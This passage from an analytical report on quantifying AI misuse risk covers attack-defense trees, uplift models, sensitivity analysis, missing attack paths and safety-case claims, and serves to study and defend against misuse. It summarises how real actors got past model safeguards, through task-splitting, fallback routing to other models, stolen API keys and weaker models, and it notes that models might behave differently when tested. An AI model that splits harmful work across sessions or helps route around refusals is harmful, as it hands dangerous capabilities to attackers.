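Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They recommend using the numbers for comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first, and hope that publishing them will let other experts say exactly where they disagree. Limited evidence suggests that experts do notice wrong numbers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three, but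 this was only one person, working in a field with good records.

### Chains, networks and trees

The cyber study rejected attack trees as the wrong level of abstraction. A tree would have to describe one particular network, but attackers face thousands of different ones. Data about particular networks are scarce, and the experts would have had to estimate far too many numbers. The first reason doesn't apply to a misuse tree, because the developer has only one system to describe and knows it well. Red teams can supply some of the missing data, but the number of estimates remains a problem for any large tree.

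SaferAI's alternative is an AND node in the form of a chain, where the attacker must succeed at every step. It improves on a the basic AND node by having experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. This avoids assuming that the steps are independent, as does testing safeguards in sequence.

The chains sit inside a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability at each node depends on the nodes that point to it, so one cause can affect several steps. Suppose half the users in the invented tree are skilled. Skilled users get past the refusal training with probability 0.9 and the output classifier with probability 0.19, while the others do so with probabilities 0.1 and 0.01. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.1, as in the original tree. But the chance of getting past both is now (0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.01) / 2 = 0.086 instead of 0.05, and the probability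 of path A rises from 0.04 to 0.069. An ordinary tree leaves out this increase because it has no node for the user's skill.

Accounting for dependence between quantities requires more estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten quantities form 45. A tree with a hundred leaves has 4,950 pairs. Most risk models assume independence instead.

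Trees and networks can also be combined. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they don't reject trees, and they place small ones inside their networks. Besides AND and OR nodes, they use a CHOICE node, where any option would be enough but the attacker can try only one. A CHOICE node in the invented tree would settle whether the root value is 0.05 or 0.088. They also mention a standard correction called a leak term, a small probability that the attacker succeeds in some way the model leaves out. They set it to zero for simplicity, and an attack-defense tree without a leak term also treats that probability as zero.

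The methodology paper also describes a drawback of detail that applies to all kinds of trees. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such attacks. Once the analyst breaks the attack into smaller steps, the experts can consider only the methods in the diagram, and each expert may picture a different one. The combined estimate may then not match any attack that could really happen.

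SaferAI's risk models contain no safeguards. They assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, because determined users could still jailbreak the leading AI models. The cyber study suggests later adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. An attack-defense tree could supply that factor, since the probability at its root is the chance of getting past the safeguards. The developer would use a tree for this part, which it can test, and a chain with expert estimates for what the attacker does afterwards.

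### From evasion time to harm

Clymer and colleagues connect the two parts with what they call an uplift model, which uses the attacker's time in place of a single probability of access. It has seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts to cause large-scale harm per year | Experts |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts |
| *f(t)* | How the time people are willing to spend is distributed | Experts |
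| *p_none(t)* | Chance of success after time *t* without the model | Experts |
| *p_pre(t)* | The same with the model but without safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| *Q* | Requests per day that a user makes without safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| *E(r)* | Time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | Red team |

Only the last input comes from the red team. The model then has four equations:

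1. *U = R_post − R_none*
2. *R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt*
3. *R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt*
4. *p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)*

*U* is the uplift, *R_none* is the yearly damage without the model, and *R_post* is the yearly damage with the model and its safeguards. The integrals average the chance of success over people who give up at different times. The fourth equation means that a user of the safeguarded model makes the same progress as a user of the unprotected one, but later, because evasion takes time.

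The second equation is corrected here. The printed version uses *p_pre*, the success curve with the model available, but under the definitions it should use the curve without the model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. Half the people making these attempts give up after 60 days and the other half after 100. Without safeguards, they make two requests a day. Evading the safeguards adds a total of 30 days for the first 60 requests and 40 days for the first 120. By day 60, a user of the safeguarded model has therefore made 60 requests, which would take 30 days without safeguards and gives a 4% chance of success. By day 100, they have made 120 requests, which would take 60 days without safeguards.

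| Time spent | No model | Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 100 days | 2% | 16% | 10% |
| Expected damage per year | $150 million | $1.3 billion | $700 million |

The uplift is $700 million − $150 million = $550 million a year, compared with $1.15 billion without safeguards. The second equation as printed would give an uplift of $700 million − $1.3 billion = −$600 million, which would mean that releasing the model makes the world safer.

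Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false, but maintain that a developer can make all of them conservative:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Users make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
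- Users need a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more.

The SaferAI study gives reason to doubt the second and fourth. In its models, AI can also change the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and in some scenarios these changes account for much of the increase. The third matters less than it seems to, because expected damage adds up the same way whether or not the attempts are related. But if one person finds a jailbreak and shares it, evasion becomes quicker for everyone, so *E(r)* is too high.

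The fourth equation can also err in the developer's favor. Suppose the safeguards keep a user from getting any answers for 60 days. The equation gives a user who stops on day 60 no chance of success, although someone who never used the model has a 1% chance. Some users would waste those 60 days, but others would give up on the model and carry on without it. A cautious developer should therefore use the larger of *p_post* and *p_none*.

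Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but advise caution when a safety case depends heavily on the model's details.

### A 21-fold range

In the invented tree, uncertainty about the leaves quickly reaches the root. Suppose experts agree on everything except the chance of passing the output classifier, which they put between 0.01 and 0.3, and the chance that path B works, which they put between 0.01 and 0.2.

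The probability of Path A then lies between 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.004 and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12. The root probability lies between 1 − 0.996 × 0.99 = 0.014 and 1 − 0.88 × 0.8 = 0.296, so the highest value is 21 times the lowest. The earlier estimate of 8.8% is inside this range, but a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that 2% or 25% would have been just as defensible.

An analyst can report the whole range. *QuADTool* (Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2024) presents software that does this for attack-defense trees. Each leaf gets a value, a margin of error and a confidence level, and the program calculates all three for the root. In one example, an attacker tries to break into a digital electricity meter, and each of the five leaves has a margin of about 3 percentage points or less at 95% confidence. The root's value is 46%, with a range of 34% to 58%. The guaranteed confidence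 falls to 77%, which is the chance that all five leaves are within their margins (0.95⁵). With a hundred leaves, it would be below 1%. This is a worst case, since errors on different leaves often cancel out, but a large tree still needs very good data to give a useful guarantee.

The margins in that example came from a thousand simulated trials per leaf, but an expert's guess comes with no trials from which to calculate a margin. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) offers a method for such cases. The analyst gives each leaf a "fuzzy number", which is a set of possible values, each graded by how well it fits what the analyst knows. The method then uses these to calculate a fuzzy number for the root. This shows more of the analyst's uncertainty than a single figure would, but the analyst still has to choose the grades.

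A Monte Carlo simulation would give a narrower range for the invented tree. If it draws both uncertain values at random and treats every doubling within their ranges as equally likely, nine out of ten results fall between about 0.023 and 0.205. The range shrinks from 21-fold to 9-fold because the analyst assumed that the two values are unrelated and that the extremes are rare. Nobody has learned anything new about the safeguards. The result is only as reliable as these assumptions, so an auditor should ask for the full range as well.

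Buldas and colleagues try to avoid some of the guessing. Their method accepts a value at any node, along with comparisons such as "this attack is more common than that one", and searches for leaf values that fit. If the data contradict each other, it finds the conflict or the closest compromise. The method would suit red-team results well, since the analyst could enter one figure for the refusal training and the classifier together instead of inventing one for each. But many sets of leaf values may fit the same data, so the method may not find the true ones.

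### Cautious values and better measurements

A developer could also use the worst plausible value for every leaf, which gives a root value of 0.296. If the safety case still works with that figure, it doesn't matter that the true value is unknown. But the safety margins multiply, so a developer who doubles each of ten factors overstates the risk about a thousandfold if the original guesses were right. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations like this risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. The total may also still be too low, even with cautious leaves. Jackson and colleagues observe that many risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their results are closer to a lower bound.

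Sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see how much the result moves, is more useful here. In the invented tree it gives the following:

| What is still uncertain | Lowest root | Highest root | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values | 0.014 | 0.296 | 21 |
| Only path B (classifier known to be 0.1) | 0.050 | 0.232 | 4.7 |
| Only the classifier (path B known to be 0.05) | 0.054 | 0.164 | 3.0 |

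If the developer can measure only one of these, it should choose path B, since that leaves the smaller range. But path B may involve stealing an account, which a red team can't legally do. The analysis may also find that no single input is worth measuring. In the cyber study, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so settling any one would have left most of it.

### Rankings and attacker time

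Jackson and colleagues suggest that a ranking may be trustworthy even when the numbers behind it aren't. Two models could disagree about the yearly damage and still agree on which safeguard reduces it most. The invented tree supports this only in part. Suppose the developer can either halve the chance of passing the classifier or halve the chance that path B works:

| Values within the experts' ranges | Root now | After halving the classifier value | After halving path B |
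|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 0.3, path B 0.01 | 0.129 | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Classifier 0.1, path B 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| Classifier 0.01, path B 0.2 | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.104 |

The better choice changes within the range, so the ranking isn't automatically reliable. But it depends only on whether path A or path B is more likely to work. Experts may be able to judge that with some confidence even if they would be embarrassed to put a probability on either path.

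Attacker time seems a better measure than probability, because red teams measure hours directly. Suppose the 40 hours for the classifier could be anything from 10 to 200, and the 30 hours for path B anything from 20 to 60. Path A then takes between 25 and 215 hours, but the minimum time at the root is still between 20 and 60, so the large uncertainty about the slower path hardly matters.

This works only if the hours already include failed attempts. If they are hours per attempt, the estimate again depends on the uncertain probabilities. The average time to succeed on the quicker path would then be anywhere from 150 to 3,000 hours, using the experts' ranges and the original hours. A red team avoids this problem by recording the total time until it succeeds, including failed attempts.

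Even with a perfect measurement of the time an attack takes, experts would still have to estimate how many attackers would spend that time, which is *f(t)* in Clymer and colleagues' model. Murray and colleagues chose probability for their methodology partly because cost mixes time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into each other, though they concede that cost may give a simpler measure of uplift. For a misuse tree, time seems the better choice because it keeps guesses about people's motives in a separate part of the argument. If those guesses were in the tree, an auditor could mistake them for measurements.

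### Decisions that survive the uncertainty

Some conclusions hold across the whole 21-fold range. If fifty people tried both paths independently, the chance that at least one would get the forbidden answer is 50% at the root's lowest value and almost 100% at its highest. So whichever expert is right, a developer can't claim that nobody will get the answer. It would have to argue that one answer is not enough to do serious harm, or that very few people will try.

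A limit on the root is also easy to apply when it lies outside the range. The safeguards fail if the developer has promised to keep the chance per user below 1%, and they pass if the promised limit is 30%. If the limit is 10%, the result is unclear until someone measures path B or the classifier more precisely.

Comparisons remain valid when the unknown quantities cancel out. In the uplift example, the safeguards reduce the uplift from $1.15 billion to $550 million, or by about half. This proportion doesn't depend on the number of attempts per year or the damage each does, as long as the safeguards don't change either. A developer that doesn't know how many people will try can therefore still use the model to compare two sets of safeguards.

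An absolute limit on harm, such as the one-in-ten-million limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, is much harder to defend because errors in the estimates don't cancel out. If experts could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction about both the number of attempts and the damage, the expected damage could be a hundred times higher or lower than estimated, even before accounting for uncertainty about the safeguards. Better red-teaming would improve only the estimate of how well the safeguards work.

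## Records from deployed models and the problem of missing paths

The wide range in the invented tree came from two leaves with uncertain values, but the analyst had at least drawn both. A path that nobody has drawn has no value or range, and better estimates of the other leaves don't make up for the omission.

Suppose the invented tree omits a path C, which works with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one path works is then 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.270, about three times the 0.088 that the developer calculated. If path C takes 2 hours, the attacker's minimum time falls from 30 hours to 2.

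Leaving out a child of an OR node has the same effect on the calculation as giving it a probability of zero or an infinite time. The root value is therefore the same whether a path is impossible or the analyst forgot it.

Leaving an attack out of the tree, including an attack on a defense, makes the system look safer than it is, while leaving out an obstacle or a defense errs on the safe side by making the attack look easier than it is. Even a missing attack that is unlikely to succeed can matter. If the developer has promised to keep the root probability below 10%, a missing path with a probability of 1.4% is enough to break the promise.

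The problem extends beyond attack-defense trees. According to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), the central limitation of current risk analysis for advanced AI is that analysts can't list the large-scale harms they are supposed to assign probabilities to.

### Misuse that took another route

Records of real use show what people do when they choose the harmful requests and the rules themselves, instead of the developer choosing them for a planned test. The fullest set is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so they can't show how common each kind of misuse is, but they are more useful for finding attack paths that an analyst might not have drawn.

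One such path is to split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how spies who targeted some thirty organizations gave the model small tasks without the context that would have revealed their purpose, and told it that it was working for a legitimate security firm. In 2026, a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles also hid the software's purpose, and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole plan. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why.

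The invented tree can't include this path because its root is "a user gets one full forbidden answer", and someone who splits up a project may never need one. The analyst would have to change the root, not just add a leaf. The new root could be something like "a user completes a harmful project", with branches for the ways of assembling the project from permitted answers. An output classifier that checks one answer at a time could get a perfect score in a red-team test and still not block those branches.

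Another group of users found a way to get around refusals with little effort. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent questions Claude would refuse to another company's model. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and the same research could help in developing vaccines, but the technique would work for anyone. In the invented tree, getting past a refusal takes hours of work, while on this platform it took the user none. The platform could also keep using Claude for everything it didn't refuse, and Claude wrote much of the code for the fallback.

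In the third case, a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organizations using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Programs use these keys as passwords to reach a model. The activity looked like the customers' own, and the hacker could switch to another key if one stopped working, which undermines account bans. Under the earlier assumptions, banning an account after two failed attempts limited the chance of success to 0.35, because each ban had a one-in-five chance of shutting the user out for good. Someone with an endless supply of stolen keys is never shut out and would eventually succeed.

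Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses, fall between planned tests and records of real use. Participants choose their own methods, so they can find paths that the developer didn't think of. But they look for whatever the company pays for. A bounty for getting a model to fulfill harmful requests, like the one in Clymer and colleagues' plan, gives them no reason to report how to do harm with permitted requests. Participants also decide what to disclose. Anthropic describes a criminal who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies while also breaking into and extorting them.

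### Misuse that leaves no record

A developer's records include only the misuse that someone noticed, so they overrepresent the paths the developer monitors well. Suppose ten people use a path on which the developer detects 90% of misuse, and a hundred use one on which it detects 5%. The records will contain about nine cases from the first path and five from the second, although ten times as many people use the second. This selection bias is especially bad for finding paths missing from the tree, because developers build their monitoring around the paths they already know.

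The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* finds it most encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the cases in its September report. Those detections are good news, but the report can only include operations that somebody detected, so it would look much the same whether Anthropic caught nine in ten operations or one in ten.

The biology platform almost went unnoticed because its requests normally went through a service that keeps no data, which hid their content. Anthropic uncovered it by following up on one request that a classifier had blocked. The company has also searched without a prior alert. In one search, it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

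Even when an operation is detected, a developer sees only the part that ran on its own model. Anthropic made this point about the 2025 spying campaign, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. No single company's records would then contain the whole path. Outsiders sometimes see more. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the militant group Boko Haram has made AI part of its fighting and daily operations.

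Records can also change because detection changes. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They think attackers are doing riskier things, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

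A short list of recorded incidents is as consistent with rare misuse as with poor detection. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the threats people expect are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap and reliable technology to anything sophisticated. A developer could try to tell rare misuse from poor detection by having red teamers misuse the live system without warning the people who monitor it. If the monitors caught 12 of 20 staged operations, nine real cases on record would suggest about 15 in all. But the red teamers could only stage the kinds of misuse they had thought of, so the estimate would still leave out missing paths.

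### Paths outside the tree's boundary

Analysts also leave out some paths on purpose. A tree for one developer's model usually omits paths that use open-weight models, other companies' hosted models, or stolen copies of the developer's model. Whether these omissions are legitimate depends on what the developer claims.

Open-weight models are the most obvious alternative for someone who keeps getting refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese one, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. The evasion cost for such a model is close to zero, so the remaining question is how much less it can do than the best hosted models. Recent estimates express this as a lag:

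| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro), general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo), general ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model on hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight models on hacking | 4–7 months |

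In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Developers may have reached it earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer. The hacking figures come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warns that the narrower gap doesn't show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps closed models made in April 2026.

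If the claim is that nobody can get a forbidden answer from any AI model, these paths belong in the tree, and they make the claim false for most answers that an open-weight model can give. No developer could change that by improving its own safeguards. If the claim is about uplift, the developer can leave these paths out of the tree as long as it counts them in the risk that would exist without its model.

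In the earlier uplift example, the expected damage was $150 million a year without the model and $700 million with the safeguarded model, so the uplift was $550 million. Suppose someone then releases an open-weight model that raises the chance of success without the developer's model from 1% to 3% after 60 days and from 2% to 8% after 100 days. The expected damage without the developer's model rises to $550 million, and the uplift falls to $150 million. The developer's safety case is now much stronger, although its safeguards are no better and the expected damage with its model is still $700 million.

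Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the uplift could easily think that the danger has passed. The argument also fails if every company uses it. If three companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that removing its model would change little, because users would switch to the other two. All three would then pass, and nobody would be responsible for the total danger. Companies could point to many weak models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism.

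The lag limits how far a developer can rely on this argument. If open-weight models are three months behind, the argument doesn't apply to a capability that only the newest hosted models have until open-weight models catch up. The developer's safeguards therefore matter most in the first months after release.

Leaving out other models is also misleading when people use them together. An analyst who draws "use our model" and "use another model" as two children of an OR node assumes that the user picks one. The biology platform used both, sending each question to whichever model would answer it. The analyst should therefore add the other model as an alternative at each step the safeguards block. Otherwise the tree will assign many hours to steps that took the user almost no time. The alternative can also be one of the company's own older models. Anthropic found a researcher outside the US using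 two of its weakest models to plan experiments on a dangerous strain of bird flu, since the classifiers on its stronger models block such work. It estimates that the weaker models gave only limited help, so the safeguards reduced the uplift, but a tree for the newest model alone would leave out that help.

Thieves who copied the model's weights could run it without classifiers or bans. Unlike the danger from other companies' models, this danger exists only if the developer trains the model, so any resulting harm counts as uplift. A developer can leave this path out of the tree only if another part of the safety case shows that the weights are secure.

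The same reasoning applies to distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs, including the makers of Kimi and GLM, of doing this with Claude on a large scale and without permission, and points out that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model. If that is right, the leading open-weight models depend partly on Claude, and an uplift calculation that treats them as part of a world without Claude overstates the danger in that world and understates the uplift. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of these models' ability comes from distillation, so the size of this error is unclear.

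### Looking for the missing paths

Analysts can start from a shared catalog of attacks. Guru and colleagues tested the best-known one, MITRE ATT&CK, against real misuse. All 13,873 actions they recorded by the 832 banned accounts fitted a category in the catalog, but this is limited evidence of its coverage because they had chosen accounts with enough detail to map onto it. The catalog also had no entry for using an AI agent to link many steps together and decide what to do next without a human, which was what made the most dangerous attackers dangerous. The group behind the 2025 spying campaign got the highest possible risk score, 100, but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. An analyst who built a tree from the catalog could include all 30 techniques and still greatly overestimate how long the attack would take.

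A catalog can only contain attacks that somebody has already described, and ATT&CK covers only hacking.

Several teams could also draw trees separately, and the overlap between them would give a rough idea of how much they all missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 paths, another finds 15, and 10 paths are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's paths. If it also found half of all the paths, there are about 30, of which the two teams have found 25. But the teams will probably have read the same reports and thought of the same obvious attacks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If they shared 14 paths instead of 10, the estimate would be 21.4 paths, barely more than the 21 they had found. Nobody appears to have tried this for a misuse tree.

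There is some evidence that outsiders notice different things. A September opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI companies to treat conventional weapons about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic's report that month described the Yemeni group and announced new classifiers for explosives and weapons development. A developer that had asked outside terrorism experts to draw the tree might have found the conventional weapons branch sooner. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might each contribute to an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions, so anyone can later check whether the list included what happened.

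An analyst could instead admit that the list is incomplete and add a leaf called "unknown path" under the root. This leaf makes the same correction as the leak term that Murray and colleagues set to zero. To choose its value, the developer could ask 30 red teamers to look for any path that is not in the tree. If none of them succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 9.5% of similar people would. Entering 0.095 for the unknown path raises the root's value from 0.088 to 0.175. This estimate is much better than a guess, but it covers only attackers who are no more skilled or patient than the red teamers and who stay within the law, which excludes people with stolen keys.

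An unknown path is harder to handle when the tree estimates time. If the analyst guesses that the path takes more than 30 hours, the root value doesn't change, but a lower guess becomes the root value regardless of the rest of the tree. A developer that reports evasion time would do better to state separately how long people searched for a quicker path without finding one.

The developer can also set rules for reopening the tree, such as whenever someone finds misuse on a path it doesn't include. Anthropic already does something similar for its safeguards, which it says it improved using each case in its September report. A tree may need revision soon after a ban. When Anthropic banned the biology platform's accounts in May, the operator was back within days, and within weeks was working from ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through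 Anthropic's partners. These events should have led an analyst to revise the leaf for regaining access and add a path through partners.

Incidents shouldn't be the only reason to update the tree. A new open-weight model can quickly change the uplift, so the developer should recalculate it when one comes out instead of waiting for a yearly review. Updating after incidents also works only if somebody detects them.

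Some defenses work against paths that nobody has drawn, because they apply after the paths have joined. In the data center, the cameras protect against every way of defeating the guard, including ways that aren't on the list. Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that stopping sophisticated users from misusing models isn't practical, partly because they can turn to open ones. He recommends concentrating on the downstream effects of misuse. For a biological weapon, that could mean having suppliers check who is ordering dangerous materials.

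Suppose the root of the invented tree is a completed weapon, any successful path leads to one, and such a check stops half of all attempts. With the missing path C included, the check would reduce the chance of success from 0.270 to 0.135. Halving the chance of passing the output classifier instead would reduce it only to 0.255, because the classifier doesn't affect paths B and C. But the developer usually can't install a downstream check itself, so it would have to show that suppliers or governments carry it out.

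## How a tree would fit into a safety case

A developer that has drawn a tree and measured its leaves still needs a set of claims that users won't succeed at misuse, with evidence for each claim. Clymer and colleagues wrote a full set for their imaginary developer, and it shows where a tree would help.

### The claims in the misuse case

The top claim is that the model doesn't raise the risk of some class of harm, such as large-scale cyberattacks, above a set threshold. Slightly simplified, these are the claims under it:

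| Claim | Evidence in the example | What a tree could add |
|---|---|---|
| The model can push the risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one pathway | Expert assessment of capability tests | The other pathways, with a reason for dismissing each |
| The test requests represent what users on that pathway would ask | Expert assessment | A check that the requests cover every step where the model helps |
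| The main red-team test doesn't overstate the safeguards | The red team's skills, pay and access; reasons to expect the model to behave normally in tests | Little |
| The estimate for account bans doesn't overstate the delay | A second red team; expert assessment | The place of bans among the other steps |
| The uplift model doesn't understate the risk, now or over the next month | Expert assessment | Little |
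| The estimated risk is below the threshold | None, as it supposedly follows from the definition of the threshold | A calculation |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Company policy | Nothing |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Company policy; a judgment that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them | Branches for removing or avoiding them |

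Seven of the 20 pieces of evidence the case cites are wholly or partly expert assessment. A real developer would need a measured figure to show that the estimated risk is below the threshold, but an imaginary one has no results to report.

Everything else in the case depends on the claim that only one pathway matters. Suppose the harm is a large-scale cyberattack and the pathway is writing a computer virus. If the case says only that experts consider this the one important pathway, a reviewer can only decide whether to trust them. If the developer draws an OR node with a child for each pathway, the reviewer might see that the experts also considered phishing and dismissed it because criminals already have good tools for it. The claim also covers only novices, so the tree would need branches for skilled criminals and state hackers. The tree would still rely on expert judgment, but a reviewer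 could dispute each judgment separately.

Listing the pathways also shows a gap in the logic. Suppose the chosen pathway accounts for 60% of the threshold and three others for 20% each. The other three together stay below the threshold, so the model can exceed it only with help from the chosen pathway, as the first claim requires. The chosen pathway alone is also below the threshold, yet all four together reach 120% of it. Clymer and colleagues give a stronger version of the claim in their paper's summary, that the model poses no risk on any other pathway. That version closes the gap, but experts would find it much harder to support.

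For harms with many pathways, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the safeguards on a task that is especially easy or close to harmless work. If users can't jailbreak the model for that task, they probably can't for the others. In a tree, one measured leaf would then represent several unmeasured ones, and the developer would have to argue that none of the unmeasured leaves is easier.

### Turning the tree into claims

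In the invented tree, path A runs through the refusal training, the output classifier and a ban, while path B uses an exempt account. A developer can convert this tree into claims as follows:

1. Reverse the root. "A user gets a forbidden answer" becomes "no user gets a forbidden answer".
2. Deny every child of an OR node. The root is an OR node, so the developer must claim that nobody succeeds by path A and that nobody succeeds by path B.
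3. Deny one child of an AND node. Path A is an AND node, so it is enough to claim that nobody passes the classifier.
4. Where the tree contains a defense, claim that it is running and that every attack on it fails. If the tree shows a stronger classifier and a way of adapting to it, for example, the developer must deny the adaptation too.
5. Stop at the leaves, and attach evidence to each remaining claim.

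This leaves two claims, that nobody gets past the output classifier and that nobody uses an exempt account. The developer could replace the first with a claim about refusal training or bans.

None of these absolute claims is true, though, since the classifier in the example lets through one request in ten. The developer has to add a time limit to the claims, and then one child of an AND node may no longer be enough to support them. Suppose the hours in the tree include failed attempts, and the developer claims that no user gets the answer within 25 hours. Getting past the classifier alone takes 40 hours, which is enough for path A, and path B takes 30. If the developer adds the identity checks that raise path B to 100 hours, it can try to claim 50 hours instead. No single step on path A takes that long, but the three steps together take 10 + 40 + 5 = 55 hours. The developer then has to defend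 all three figures and show that work on one step doesn't save time on another.

With probabilities, one child is still enough to set an upper limit on a path, because nobody can get through the path more often than through its hardest step. Path A's probability is therefore at most 0.1. The chance that at least one path works is at most the sum of the two paths' limits, 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so a developer can claim "at most 15%" without assuming independence. To claim the 8.8% calculated earlier, the developer would have to add a claim that the steps and paths are independent and support it with evidence.

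### Claims from outside the tree

"Deny every child" covers only the children in the diagram, so the developer must also claim that the diagram is complete. Security engineers are familiar with this problem. *Resolute* (2014), which presents a language for such arguments, includes an example that addresses a list of security hazards one by one and holds only if the list includes all the reasonable hazards.

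A developer can prove part of this claim by choosing the first branches carefully. Anyone who gets an answer from the model either uses the developer's service or runs a copy of the model elsewhere. Anyone who uses the service has an ordinary account, has an exempt account, or gets in without an account. These options cover every case by definition, and the developer can check the account types against its own records. The invented tree lacks branches for copying the model and for getting in without an account. This method stops working further down the tree, because nobody can list every way of disguising a request. There the developer can only report its search for missing paths.

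The developer must also claim that its tests resemble deployment. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's requests, except through ordinary patching, because safeguards trained that way might work only against the red team. The developer also has to argue that the model isn't behaving differently because it is being tested. Clymer and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and that models don't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass testing. The second argument depends on what models can do, so a developer would have to check it again for each new model.

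The last claim is that the safeguards stay in place and keep working. This depends on timing, which an ordinary attack-defense tree can't represent. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because a novice needs a long time to complete an attempt. A developer that reacts within one month would therefore be fast enough. They concede that this reasoning doesn't hold for harms that someone could cause within days.

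### A fragment in a standard notation

*SmartGSN* (2024) calls Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) the most popular graphical notation for safety cases. In GSN, a claim is called a goal and drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how a goal follows from the goals beneath it. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to evidence. A diamond marks a goal that still lacks support, and other symbols hold context and assumptions. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the full rules.

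Written as an outline instead of a diagram, the claim about 50 hours looks like this:

- Goal 1: A novice needs more than 50 hours to get a forbidden answer from the model.
  - Context: A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Hours include failed attempts. The claim covers one version of the model, with identity checks.
  - Strategy: Argue over every path in the attack-defense tree.
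    - Goal 2: The tree contains every path that takes a novice 50 hours or less. (Undeveloped)
    - Goal 3: Path A takes more than 50 hours.
      - Strategy: Add the hours for the three steps.
      - Assumption: Work on one step doesn't save time on another.
      - Goal 4: Passing the refusal training takes at least 10 hours. Solution: red-team results.
      - Goal 5: Passing the output classifier takes at least 40 hours. Solution: red-team results.
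      - Goal 6: Regaining access after a ban takes at least 5 hours. Solution: results of the ban test.
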